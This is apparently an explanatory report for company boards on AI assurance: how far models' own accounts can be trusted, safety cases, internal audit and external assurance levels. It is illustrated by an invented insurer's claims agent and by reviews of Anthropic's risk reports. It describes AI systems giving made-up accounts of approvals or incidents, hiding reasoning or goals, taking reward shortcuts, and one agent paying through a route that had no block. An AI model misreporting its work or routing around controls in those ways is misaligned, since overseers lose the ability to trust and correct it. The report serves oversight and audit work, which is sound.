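After the May incident, users asked Grok what had happened. It replied that a "rogue employee" had changed its prompt without permission, and when a journalist asked whether that employee was Musk, it answered that this was very unlikely. xAI had not said who made the change. Most of Grok's reply matched what xAI had already published, and nothing suggests that it had access to the company's internal records, but a reader could easily have taken the reply for inside information.

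The insurer's agent can mislead in the same way. Asked about the $9,000 payment, it might answer that a named adjuster approved it at 10:14. If the approval record is part of the model's input, the answer may be a correct copy. If the record is missing, the model can still produce a name and a time, because it generates likely text in both cases. The payment software writes its entry when the money moves, whatever the agent outputs, so that entry is a record of the payment. Putting the agent's answer in a chained log would preserve only what the agent said, whether or not it was true.

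Models' accounts of their own behaviour can still be informative. For example, Claude Mythos 5's answers to direct questions gave UK AISI's investigators grounds to doubt its reasoning that its targets were simulated. Reasoning that a model writes during a task can be more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards, provided that training has not rewarded the model for disguising its reasoning.

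After Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, anyone relying on that reasoning would have missed more than a third of the model's shortcuts. Anthropic also had to withdraw claims about Claude's beliefs that were based only on Claude's own statements. These cases support using a model's account as a lead to follow up, but not as sufficient evidence to close an inquiry.

To measure how reliable its agent's accounts are, the insurer could take 100 test payments that have no approval and ask the agent who approved each one. If the agent names an approver for even a few, staff should stop accepting its answers about approvals. If it reports all 100 as unapproved, its rate of false answers in such cases could still be as high as about 3%, by the zero-failure formula. A database query that matches payments with approvals costs less and gives the answer directly. The agent's account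 is therefore most useful for questions that no other record covers, such as why it preferred one repair estimate to another, though the insurer will also find those answers the hardest to check.

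## Safety cases as arguments that a board can challenge

The insurer's evidence about its approval rule now includes clean tests, an engineer's reading of the payment block, and a year of payments matched with approvals. Someone still has to judge whether this evidence is sufficient. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because the reasoning is written down, a director who cannot read code can still look for any weak steps and ask about them.

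### Origins and parts

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil followed after explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation. Britain has also required safety cases for railways and military aircraft. Oil platforms differ, so a fixed list of requirements may miss dangers specific to one platform. To write a safety case, an operator must find the dangers itself and show why its precautions are good enough.

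A test report records what happened in the tests, and a checklist records which steps staff completed. The insurer could have an excellent test report and a full checklist and still be wrong about next year's payments, because neither document connects what it records to a conclusion about those payments.

The conclusion of a safety case is its claim, a statement specific enough to turn out false. The evidence is what people have observed, such as test results, records or code. The argument links the evidence to the claim, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines it as a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim under investigation. Assumptions are statements that the argument needs but nobody has yet shown to be true. A defeater is a reason that, if correct, would invalidate the argument or make the claim false.

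Safety cases often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. A board paper has the same gap when it reports a clean test result and then states that the system is safe.

### A safety case for the insurer

Suppose the insurer's board will tolerate fewer than one unapproved payment in every 10,000 payments above $5,000, or about three a year. Management presents this case (the figures are invented):

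| Part | The insurer's case |
|---|---|
| Claim | Next year, fewer than 1 in 10,000 payments above $5,000 will go out without approval |
| Evidence from the mechanism | An engineer read the code of the payment block, which then stopped all 3,000 unapproved payments that testers attempted |
| Evidence from the record | All 32,000 large payments in last year's payment log have a valid earlier approval |
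| Argument | The block should stop unapproved payments, and a year of records agrees that it did |
| Assumption | Every payment the agent makes goes through the payment software |
| Possible defeater | The agent has another way to pay |

The numbers narrowly support the claim. By the zero-failure formula, 32,000 clean payments put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.0094%, below the board's 0.01%. The engineer's reading of the code adds confidence.

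A reviewer from outside the claims department then tests the assumption by comparing the payment log with the bank's list, and finds 400 large payments that are missing from the log. In the spring, staff had let the agent pay repair firms through the company's purchasing system, which has no block, so that customers would not have to pay first and wait to be reimbursed.

The claim now lacks support, but it may still be true, because people might have approved all 400 payments by email. Staff look for the approvals and cannot find 40 of them. That makes 40 breaches in 32,400 large payments, or about 1 in 810, which is twelve times the rate the board would tolerate. Unless the insurer changes something, it has no reason to expect a better result next year.

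The two lines of evidence had looked independent because one came from code and the other from records, but both relied on the same assumption, so they failed together. The insurer could have tested the block 300,000 times without learning about the purchasing system.

Management could narrow the claim to payments made through the payment software, where the original evidence still holds. That would be honest but would leave the board without an answer about the repair firms. A better fix is to add a block to the purchasing system, have an engineer read and test the block's code, and compare the logs with the bank's list every month. The block would need its own evidence. A year of 400 payments without a failure would only lower the upper limit for that route to 0.75%, so the case would have to rely mainly on the engineer's review and tests of the code.

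The insurer could also have found the problem sooner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key one fails. Under that rule, the insurer's safety case would have lapsed on the day the agent gained access to the purchasing system, before it had paid any repair firm.

### Arguments about ability, safeguards and trust

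The insurer's case concerns one rule and one payment block, but developers of frontier models have to argue about much larger harms. They mostly use three kinds of argument, which Clymer and colleagues set out in 2024. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause the harm. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause it, and relies on filters, monitors and limits on access to prevent it. In a trust argument, the developer claims that the model would not try to cause the harm even if it could get past the safeguards.

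Inability is the easiest of these arguments to test, but it weakens as models improve. Once a model passes a test, the developer needs a harder test or a different argument. By November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in effect moved from an inability argument to a safeguards argument. Bengio and colleagues reported that all three had strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could no longer rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons.

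Safeguards arguments fail in a different way, when the safeguard does not cover every use of the system. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. However well the filters performed in tests, they had no effect on those conversations, just as the insurer's block had no effect on the purchasing system. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. A security blogger's reading of that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company also raised its earlier risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon, though to no higher than "low".

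Trust arguments depend on how a model behaves when it could do harm, and the evidence comes largely from tests that the model may recognise as tests. Few developers would rely on trust alone, so published cases usually combine arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) extends an earlier Google DeepMind case, which relied on inability, by adding oversight and other controls at a company called RobotCorp. It includes a table of defeaters, many of which would defeat an inability argument alone but have less effect on a case that relies heavily on controls. One is that two claims rest on the same evaluation method, the weakness that defeated the insurer's case. Another is that the case had replaced one form of oversight with another without evidence that they were equivalent, a step that has since been dropped.

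### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Bengio and colleagues wrote that the adoption of safety cases in AI is still limited and that their suitability for general-purpose AI is contested, although several leading developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, refer to them in their safety frameworks. They also cited an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

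Anthropic's risk reports are among the fullest public examples of the approach. The company published a pilot in October 2025 on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage human work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave the unredacted text to an internal team of critics and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. A report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with four general claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* graded each claim on its reasoning and, separately, on whether METR agreed with it:

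| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Kind of argument | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Trust | Significant issues | Mostly agrees |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals | Trust | Sufficient | Agrees |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Inability | Significant issues | Uncertain |
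| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Inability and safeguards | Significant issues | Agrees |

The second claim held up well, but its value depends on the third. Finding no evidence of dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them, and METR was unsure of that. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

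METR also learned privately that one of Anthropic's sabotage experiments had methodological faults, and that the model was probably worse at sabotage than the published result implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed faults in the other experiments. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

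The next dispute concerns an inability argument that could not rest mainly on tests. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

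METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low. Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and opening line that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. Five employees at first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Anthropic's report then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

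METR disputed the argument as well as the evidence. METR argued that ruling out full automation was not enough, because a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research might still speed up AI development dangerously. It nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its reasons came largely from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible sign that the model was automating any dangerous field.

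A board should take little comfort from a sound conclusion if the safety case for it is inadequate, because the outside evidence that supports the conclusion may be missing next time. Anthropic's August report covers Model 2, an internal model that the company has no plans to release, so no record of public use can support a claim about it.

Anthropic's August report is more elaborate, with eight numbered claims about misaligned behaviour, including one that its list of threats is sufficient. It also lists limitations that work much like defeaters, such as the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, or that their abilities will change suddenly with scale. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with four claims, but in each it rates that outcome only "unlikely" or "somewhat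 unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they do not share a flaw, so a reviewer should look for assumptions common to all four.

METR has reviewed two parts of that report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of it and called their review relatively lightweight (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the result as METR questioning the method but affirming that risk is low.

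For the second part, METR had much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action while risk is still low, so this disagreement is important even though both organisations consider the risk low.

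Outsiders cannot fully check either side's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's directors should ask to see the unredacted case, since the reason for the redactions does not apply to them.

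### The Nimrod Review and paper safety

The strongest criticism of safety cases comes from military aviation, which already used them. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

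Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE presented its work as complete, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. BAE did not tell its customer how many remained.

Feakins and colleagues call safety cases that rubber-stamp a system "paper safety", and they warn that AI developers could produce them too. AI developers tend to write the case at the end, to justify a release, and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout their design, and tests only confirm this. The comparison is a little unfair, since engine designers understand their machines far better than AI developers understand their models. But an AI developer still benefits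 from starting its safety case early, while it can change the training or the product, because a week before launch it can do little except justify going ahead.

Another critic, Greenblatt, argues that safety cases harm developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Anthropic's survey gives this some support, because its wording could have nudged employees towards the answer the company's safety case needed. But METR could identify the problem because Anthropic had published a claim and its basis. A developer that only collected evidence would still have to decide whether to release the model, and outsiders could not see how it had weighed the survey.

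The usual defence against paper safety is independent challenge. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod case, but Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. A reviewer's signature is therefore weak evidence, and a board should ask which claims the reviewer disputed. METR answers that question claim by claim in its reviews. Anthropic's August report also includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent because the report is about Claude models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of the report. It had not requested one when Mowshowitz recommended, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that it do so next time.

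Stating the defeaters shows a reviewer where to start. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* treats an open defeater as a sign that the case needs more evidence, not as proof that it will fail. That is reasonable during drafting, but it could excuse leaving a defeater open for years. The Nimrod's open hazards were listed, but nobody resolved them and the customer did not know how many there were. A board can refuse to approve a system until each open defeater has an owner and a deadline, or the directors have explicitly accepted its risk.

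Companies should also record dissent before they try to resolve it. A director who read only that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold would not have known that almost a third had first answered differently. Anthropic may have been right that most of the five had misunderstood the question. A fuller record would give each person's first answer, final answer and reason for any change, so the board could judge for itself. It would also protect employees who kept to their first answer.

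These remedies make paper safety harder to hide, but a company can still treat all of them as formalities. A director can check for this by asking what the company's last few safety cases changed. The insurer could answer that its case led to a block on the purchasing system. If no case has ever delayed a launch, altered a design or narrowed a claim, the company is probably writing them to confirm decisions it has already made.

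## Internal audit of AI safety

If a board suspects that its safety cases only confirm decisions already made, it needs them checked by someone inside the company who didn't write them and doesn't work for the people who did. This is the job of internal auditors, who report directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues trace internal auditing to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

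### Internal audit and the other teams that look for faults

Suppose the insurer has three teams that help keep the claims agent safe. The safety team builds and maintains the payment block. The red team attacks the agent to find weaknesses. The compliance office explains laws and company policy to the claims staff and monitors whether they comply. An internal auditor, who does none of this work, checks whether the block worked all year, whether anyone fixed the weaknesses the red team found, and whether the compliance office's monitoring would have caught a breach.

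In the three lines model, the first line is the claims department, its engineers and the safety team, because they run the agent and its controls. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set and monitor the rules, and the third is internal audit. A red team can belong to the first or second line, and its findings deserve more weight if its members don't report to the manager whose system they attack.

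Separating the three lines keeps people from checking their own work, but it can make everyone assume somebody else has checked. If internal audit, the third line, only reads the second line's reports, its sign-off adds no new evidence, much like the independent adviser's sign-off on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case.

AI developers do not always keep the lines separate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the published safety frameworks of twelve developers and found a clearly dedicated executive risk officer only at Anthropic. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions, which is first-line work, and also oversees how the company carries out its safety policy, which seems closer to second-line work. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line the role belongs to. Someone with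 both duties is partly checking their own decisions, so the board needs someone else to check those decisions.

### One audit from start to finish

Auditors cannot examine everything every year, so the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, proposes a plan for the board to approve. To prepare it, the executive ranks the company's risks after allowing for existing controls and lists the processes that auditors could examine. In an illustrative plan for a frontier developer, Gomez and colleagues allot 100 audit days to the tests of a model's hacking ability, 100 to its safety filters and 80 to incident response.

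The insurer's audit below is invented, but it builds on a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues about a company that deleted records too early.

The auditor first sets the audit's scope, which is how the insurer investigated complaints about the claims agent from January to June. The audit does not cover whether the agent's decisions were right, and the auditor must state this in the report so that no director assumes it does. The criteria come from the insurer's own policy, which requires investigators to read the customer's full conversation with the agent before answering a complaint. The auditor also considers whether that policy is good enough.

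The auditor interviews the investigators and compares the dates of all 240 complaints with the deletion records of the agent's logs. In 91 cases (38%), software had deleted the conversation before anyone opened the complaint, because it erases all conversations after 30 days. In those cases, the investigators had relied on the agent's own summary. The auditor's written finding is that the 30-day limit may have led the insurer to reject valid complaints without knowing it. The auditor rates the problem "high" and recommends keeping all conversations for a year.

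Managers then reply in writing. The head of claims accepts the facts but wants a "medium" rating because no customer is known to have lost money. Without the missing conversations, nobody can establish whether any customer did, so the auditor keeps the rating and records the disagreement. The head of information security thinks storing every conversation for a year would intrude on customers' privacy, but agrees that from 1 November a conversation will be preserved once a complaint arrives.

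In February the auditor tests the 120 complaints received since then. Management has done what it promised, but 24 conversations (20%) are still missing because those customers complained more than 30 days after talking to the agent. The finding stays open, and the board has to choose between storing conversations for longer and accepting the gap. If the auditor had only asked whether management had completed the agreed action, the board would have heard that the problem was solved.

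### What an auditor can test without being a researcher

Nothing in that audit required knowledge of machine learning. Gomez and colleagues divide audits of a frontier developer into three levels. Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions and on what information. System-level audits examine the access controls, monitoring and incident response around a model. Model-level audits examine the model's behaviour and the tests of it. General audit skills are mostly enough for governance, and ordinary IT audit skills transfer well to the systems, but model-level work needs scarce specialists. Several of the tests they suggest fit this division:

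| Question | Evidence | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| Has the safety framework ever stopped or changed a launch? | Records of launch decisions | General audit |
| Did a launch go ahead despite unresolved safety concerns? | Unedited board and committee minutes | General audit |
| Is the model in use the one that passed the safety tests? | Cryptographic fingerprints | IT audit |
| Did the testers try hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities? | Full test results and methods | AI specialist |
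| Did engineers fix the cause of a successful attack, or only block the wording that worked? | Raw red-team reports | AI specialist |

An auditor who asks only the easier questions can badly mislead a board. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax. Before its 2017 data breach, the company had risk registers and incident policies but had not fixed a known software flaw, which attackers then used. A governance audit could have found the paperwork in order.

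Some of the worst recent lapses at AI developers were ordinary control failures. Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for almost a year. An IT auditor could have found the gap with a routine test: listing every route into the model and checking which ones produced filter records. However, the auditor might not have thought to include contractors.

### The case for internal audit at frontier developers

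Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that these companies need internal audit because they are particularly difficult to govern. Dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed. Developers struggle to prevent harm once they have deployed a model, and models can spread quickly. The risks are hard to assess, and developers do not seem to follow best practice in managing them. The board therefore cannot rely on a single test before launch, and needs someone to keep checking whether the company would notice a new danger and act on it.

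Gomez and colleagues recommend that internal auditors report to the board or its audit committee, be separate from the product and safety teams, and have no pay or other incentive tied to releasing models. A company can employ all its auditors, outsource the whole function, or employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. Gomez and colleagues think the mixed arrangement offers the best balance. A company can also change its arrangement later. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

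What auditors can conclude depends on what they can access. Policies and organisation charts show what the company intends, and procedures show how it plans to do it. Auditors need interviews, walk-throughs and incident records to learn what staff actually do, and logs or test results to check the technical controls. If the company withholds some of this, Gomez and colleagues say auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusion.

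Gomez and colleagues argue by analogy with other industries. They do not measure whether internal audit has made any AI developer safer, and they call for more research on how best to staff it.

### Capture, skills, secrecy and speed

Schuett acknowledges that senior management can capture internal audit. An executive who controls the auditors' budget, access or promotion does not have to forbid a finding, because the auditors will know which ones are unwelcome. Boards usually protect against this by appointing the chief audit executive, setting that person's pay and holding meetings without managers present. This works less well when the company's founder also dominates the board. Directors can look for capture by comparing the ratings in draft and final audit reports. Some ratings will change for good reasons, but if they nearly always become milder, managers are probably negotiating them.

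Finding auditors with the right skills is harder, since the value of an audit depends on whether the auditor can recognise a practice that doesn't work. The people who best understand a developer's safety tests often helped to design them. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before such employees audit their former team, which protects independence but temporarily worsens the shortage of skilled auditors. Outside specialists can help, though a firm that also sells consulting or software to the developer has a reason to be lenient.

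Secrecy is partly a reason for internal audit, because employees can examine material inside the company's security perimeter that it would never send to an outsider. But each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. Companies can reduce this risk by giving general auditors only governance documents and having technical auditors work in a "clean room", a closed computing environment from which they cannot copy anything. They can also limit auditors' time and number of queries. Apollo Research examined the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models under limits of this kind. Auditors rarely need to copy the model, and they can use its fingerprint to confirm which version is running.

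The most serious objection to internal audit is that it is too slow. Auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so roughly three would be released between annual audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half the time between releases, and gives only limited assurance. Automated checks can run continuously, but somebody then has to audit the checks themselves.

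The objection applies most to audits of individual models, because their findings go out of date fastest. A company's rules for who can stop a launch change much less often, so an annual audit of them remains useful through several releases. Internal auditors can therefore leave most testing of each new model to the people who already do it, and check every year whether that testing is rigorous and whether bad results change decisions. They should add an unscheduled review after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities.

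### How twelve safety frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, including the involvement of internal audit. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 25% if it covers it partially with little detail, 50% if it covers it moderately with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard.

| Company | Internal audit score | What its framework contains |
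|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | Places the framework under company-wide governance, including independent internal audit |
| G42 | 25% | Commits to independent internal audits of compliance with its policy |
| Anthropic | 25% | Mentions compliance reviews and independent validation, but no internal audit function |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | Refers to governance reviews without naming who carries them out |
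| xAI | 10% | Promises regular reviews of its own compliance, with no independent audit |
| Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI | 0% | Nothing on internal audit |

Microsoft's score was no higher because its framework does not specify whether the auditors would examine AI risks and controls or only check that staff had followed procedure.

One researcher scored the companies on the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. They published their reasons for the scores. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

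The scores measure published commitments, not what happens inside the companies. Internal audit is standard at listed companies such as Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA, so their zeros probably mean that their frameworks do not include AI safety in the auditors' remit. A director at any of the seven companies could check whether the auditors cover it by asking to see the audit plan. A company could also score points for audits that it promises but never carries out.

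Anthropic's 25% score applies to its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026, after the scoring had closed. Stelling and colleagues did score revised frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind, and these revisions made several commitments vaguer. For example, Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that reviewed its decisions, but now refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The September 2026 accord with the White House could matter more. It calls for an internal checking team at each company, but that team will amount to internal audit only if it reports to the board and does not run the controls it checks.

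### Standards for companies that use AI

A deployer can build its audits on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. A company that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and choose controls for those risks. The standard lists 38 possible controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. It must also hold internal audits at planned intervals, have top management review the results, and correct any faults.

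These audits can be weaker than the ones described above. The auditors must be impartial, but the standard does not require a separate audit department, and results go to the relevant managers, not necessarily to the board. The standard also sets no limit on how often an AI system may break a rule. Unless the directors had set a limit themselves, the insurer could meet the standard while tolerating far more unapproved payments than they would accept.

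The IIA's *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework*, updated in 2024, is guidance for auditors, not requirements for companies. It covers governance, management and internal audit, following the three lines model. A sensible first step for an auditor is to find out where the company uses AI, because the official list may omit a tool that one department bought for itself.

Banks have the longest experience of checking models. From 2011, US regulators relied on guidance known as SR 11-7, which many articles on AI governance still cite. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under this guidance, banks should keep an inventory of their models, generally validate each one before its first use, and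 monitor it afterwards, including models they buy from suppliers. Models should also face "effective challenge" from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. Internal auditors should evaluate whether the bank's whole process is rigorous, rather than repeat the validation.

SR 26-2 has two large limits. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) and AI agents, because these are new and changing quickly. If the insurer were a bank, the guidance would still not cover its claims agent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

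*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that federal examiners were already asking about AI governance, suppliers and "kill switches" (ways to shut a system down quickly) in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions and risk tiers for their examiners to use.

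The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) followed on 4 November with a framework for examining the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Its name comes from a recent executive order, but it covers the AI that banks use now. In the framework itself, the OCC (2026) lists internal audit, testing, documentation and supplier risk as sources of evidence that controls keep working. The framework creates no new supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), so boards can use it mainly as a guide to what examiners may ask.

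The OCC bases the intensity of control on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The OCC does not supervise insurers, but an insurer's auditors can use the same rule. They would then put the claims agent near the top of their audit plan because it can pay out money.

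## External auditors, their access and their independence

Internal auditors work for the company they examine, so a customer, investor or regulator who distrusts the company has little reason to rely on them. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance. An external auditor is an outside body that checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria. A "third-party" auditor is not always external in this sense. Kim and colleagues use the term for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system, which could include the company's own internal auditors. A director who reads that a third party has assessed a system should therefore ask who employs the assessor.

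### Audits, evaluations, certificates and advice

Outside bodies also do several jobs that are not full audits. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or company, and verification as confirming whether a particular claim is true. A frontier AI audit does both, judges the results against relevant standards and uses information the company does not publish. A certifier confirms that a company meets a published standard. An adviser helps the company improve and does not have to give outsiders a conclusion.

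In an evaluation, a laboratory might attack the insurer's claims agent 1,000 times and get it to attempt an unapproved payment 12 times. An auditor would also find out whether the laboratory tested the version now in use, who decided that 12 successful attacks were acceptable, and whether the payment software blocked all 12 payments.

METR, the best-known outside evaluator of frontier models, said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

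An audit also needs a claim precise enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' public claims about losing control of their systems are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature, and argues that outsiders should first investigate the open questions and publish their evidence, as scientists do. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

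That is a fair description of the largest risks, but auditors can already check many smaller claims. For example, an outside auditor could have determined from the logs whether Anthropic's biological weapons filters ran on every conversation.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance, depending on how much confidence their conclusions deserve. To give reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then states a positive opinion, for example that the accounts are fairly presented. To give limited assurance, an accountant mostly asks questions and looks for inconsistent figures, then states a negative conclusion, that nothing came to the accountant's attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. Listed companies commonly get reasonable assurance on their annual accounts and limited assurance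 on their interim accounts, if those are checked.

Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Auditors test samples and concentrate on "material" errors, meaning those large enough to influence someone who relies on the accounts.

The insurer could ask an outside firm to examine its claim that a person approved every payment above $5,000 last year. For limited assurance, the firm might read the policy, interview the head of claims and compare monthly totals. It would probably miss the 400 payments that went through the purchasing system, and could still truthfully report that nothing had come to its attention. For reasonable assurance, the firm would have to make sure the payment log was complete, most simply by comparing it with the bank's list, which would reveal the missing payments.

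In a negative conclusion, the accountant reports only that they found no sign of a problem, which can be true even if they examined very little. Directors should therefore read the description of the work before the conclusion.

### Four assurance levels for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues adapted this idea in January 2026 and proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Each level requires more access and time than the one below it and leaves auditors with less to take on trust. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

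| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditors still assume | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself is true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems, safety cases, decision records, samples of logs, and interviews across departments | The parts they sampled are typical, and the company is not deceiving them | $1 million or more |
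| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal communications | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware and short-notice visits by several teams | Nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year |

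An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but it cannot find a gap between the company's documents and its actual practice. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers use, and confirms from the records that the company followed its own release procedure. This can expose sloppy work and selective reporting of good results. Only the two highest levels are meant to catch a company that tries to deceive its auditors.

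Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This second group could include, for example, any company that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. They considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice, though some other professions would not call such brief work an audit. They judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if heavy investment began soon.

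Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including Apollo Research and METR, and would benefit if more companies bought audits. That is a reason to examine their recommendation critically, but less of a reason to doubt their list of what AAL-1 cannot detect, because the list reflects poorly on work that evaluators were already doing.

At every level above the first, the auditors examine the company as well as the model, because conclusions about one part often do not apply to the whole. A developer may protect its public service well but leave its training computers exposed, and a thief who steals a model can run it without the public safeguards. An audit limited to OpenAI's released models would not have had to cover the internal software service that models under test used to reach the internet in July.

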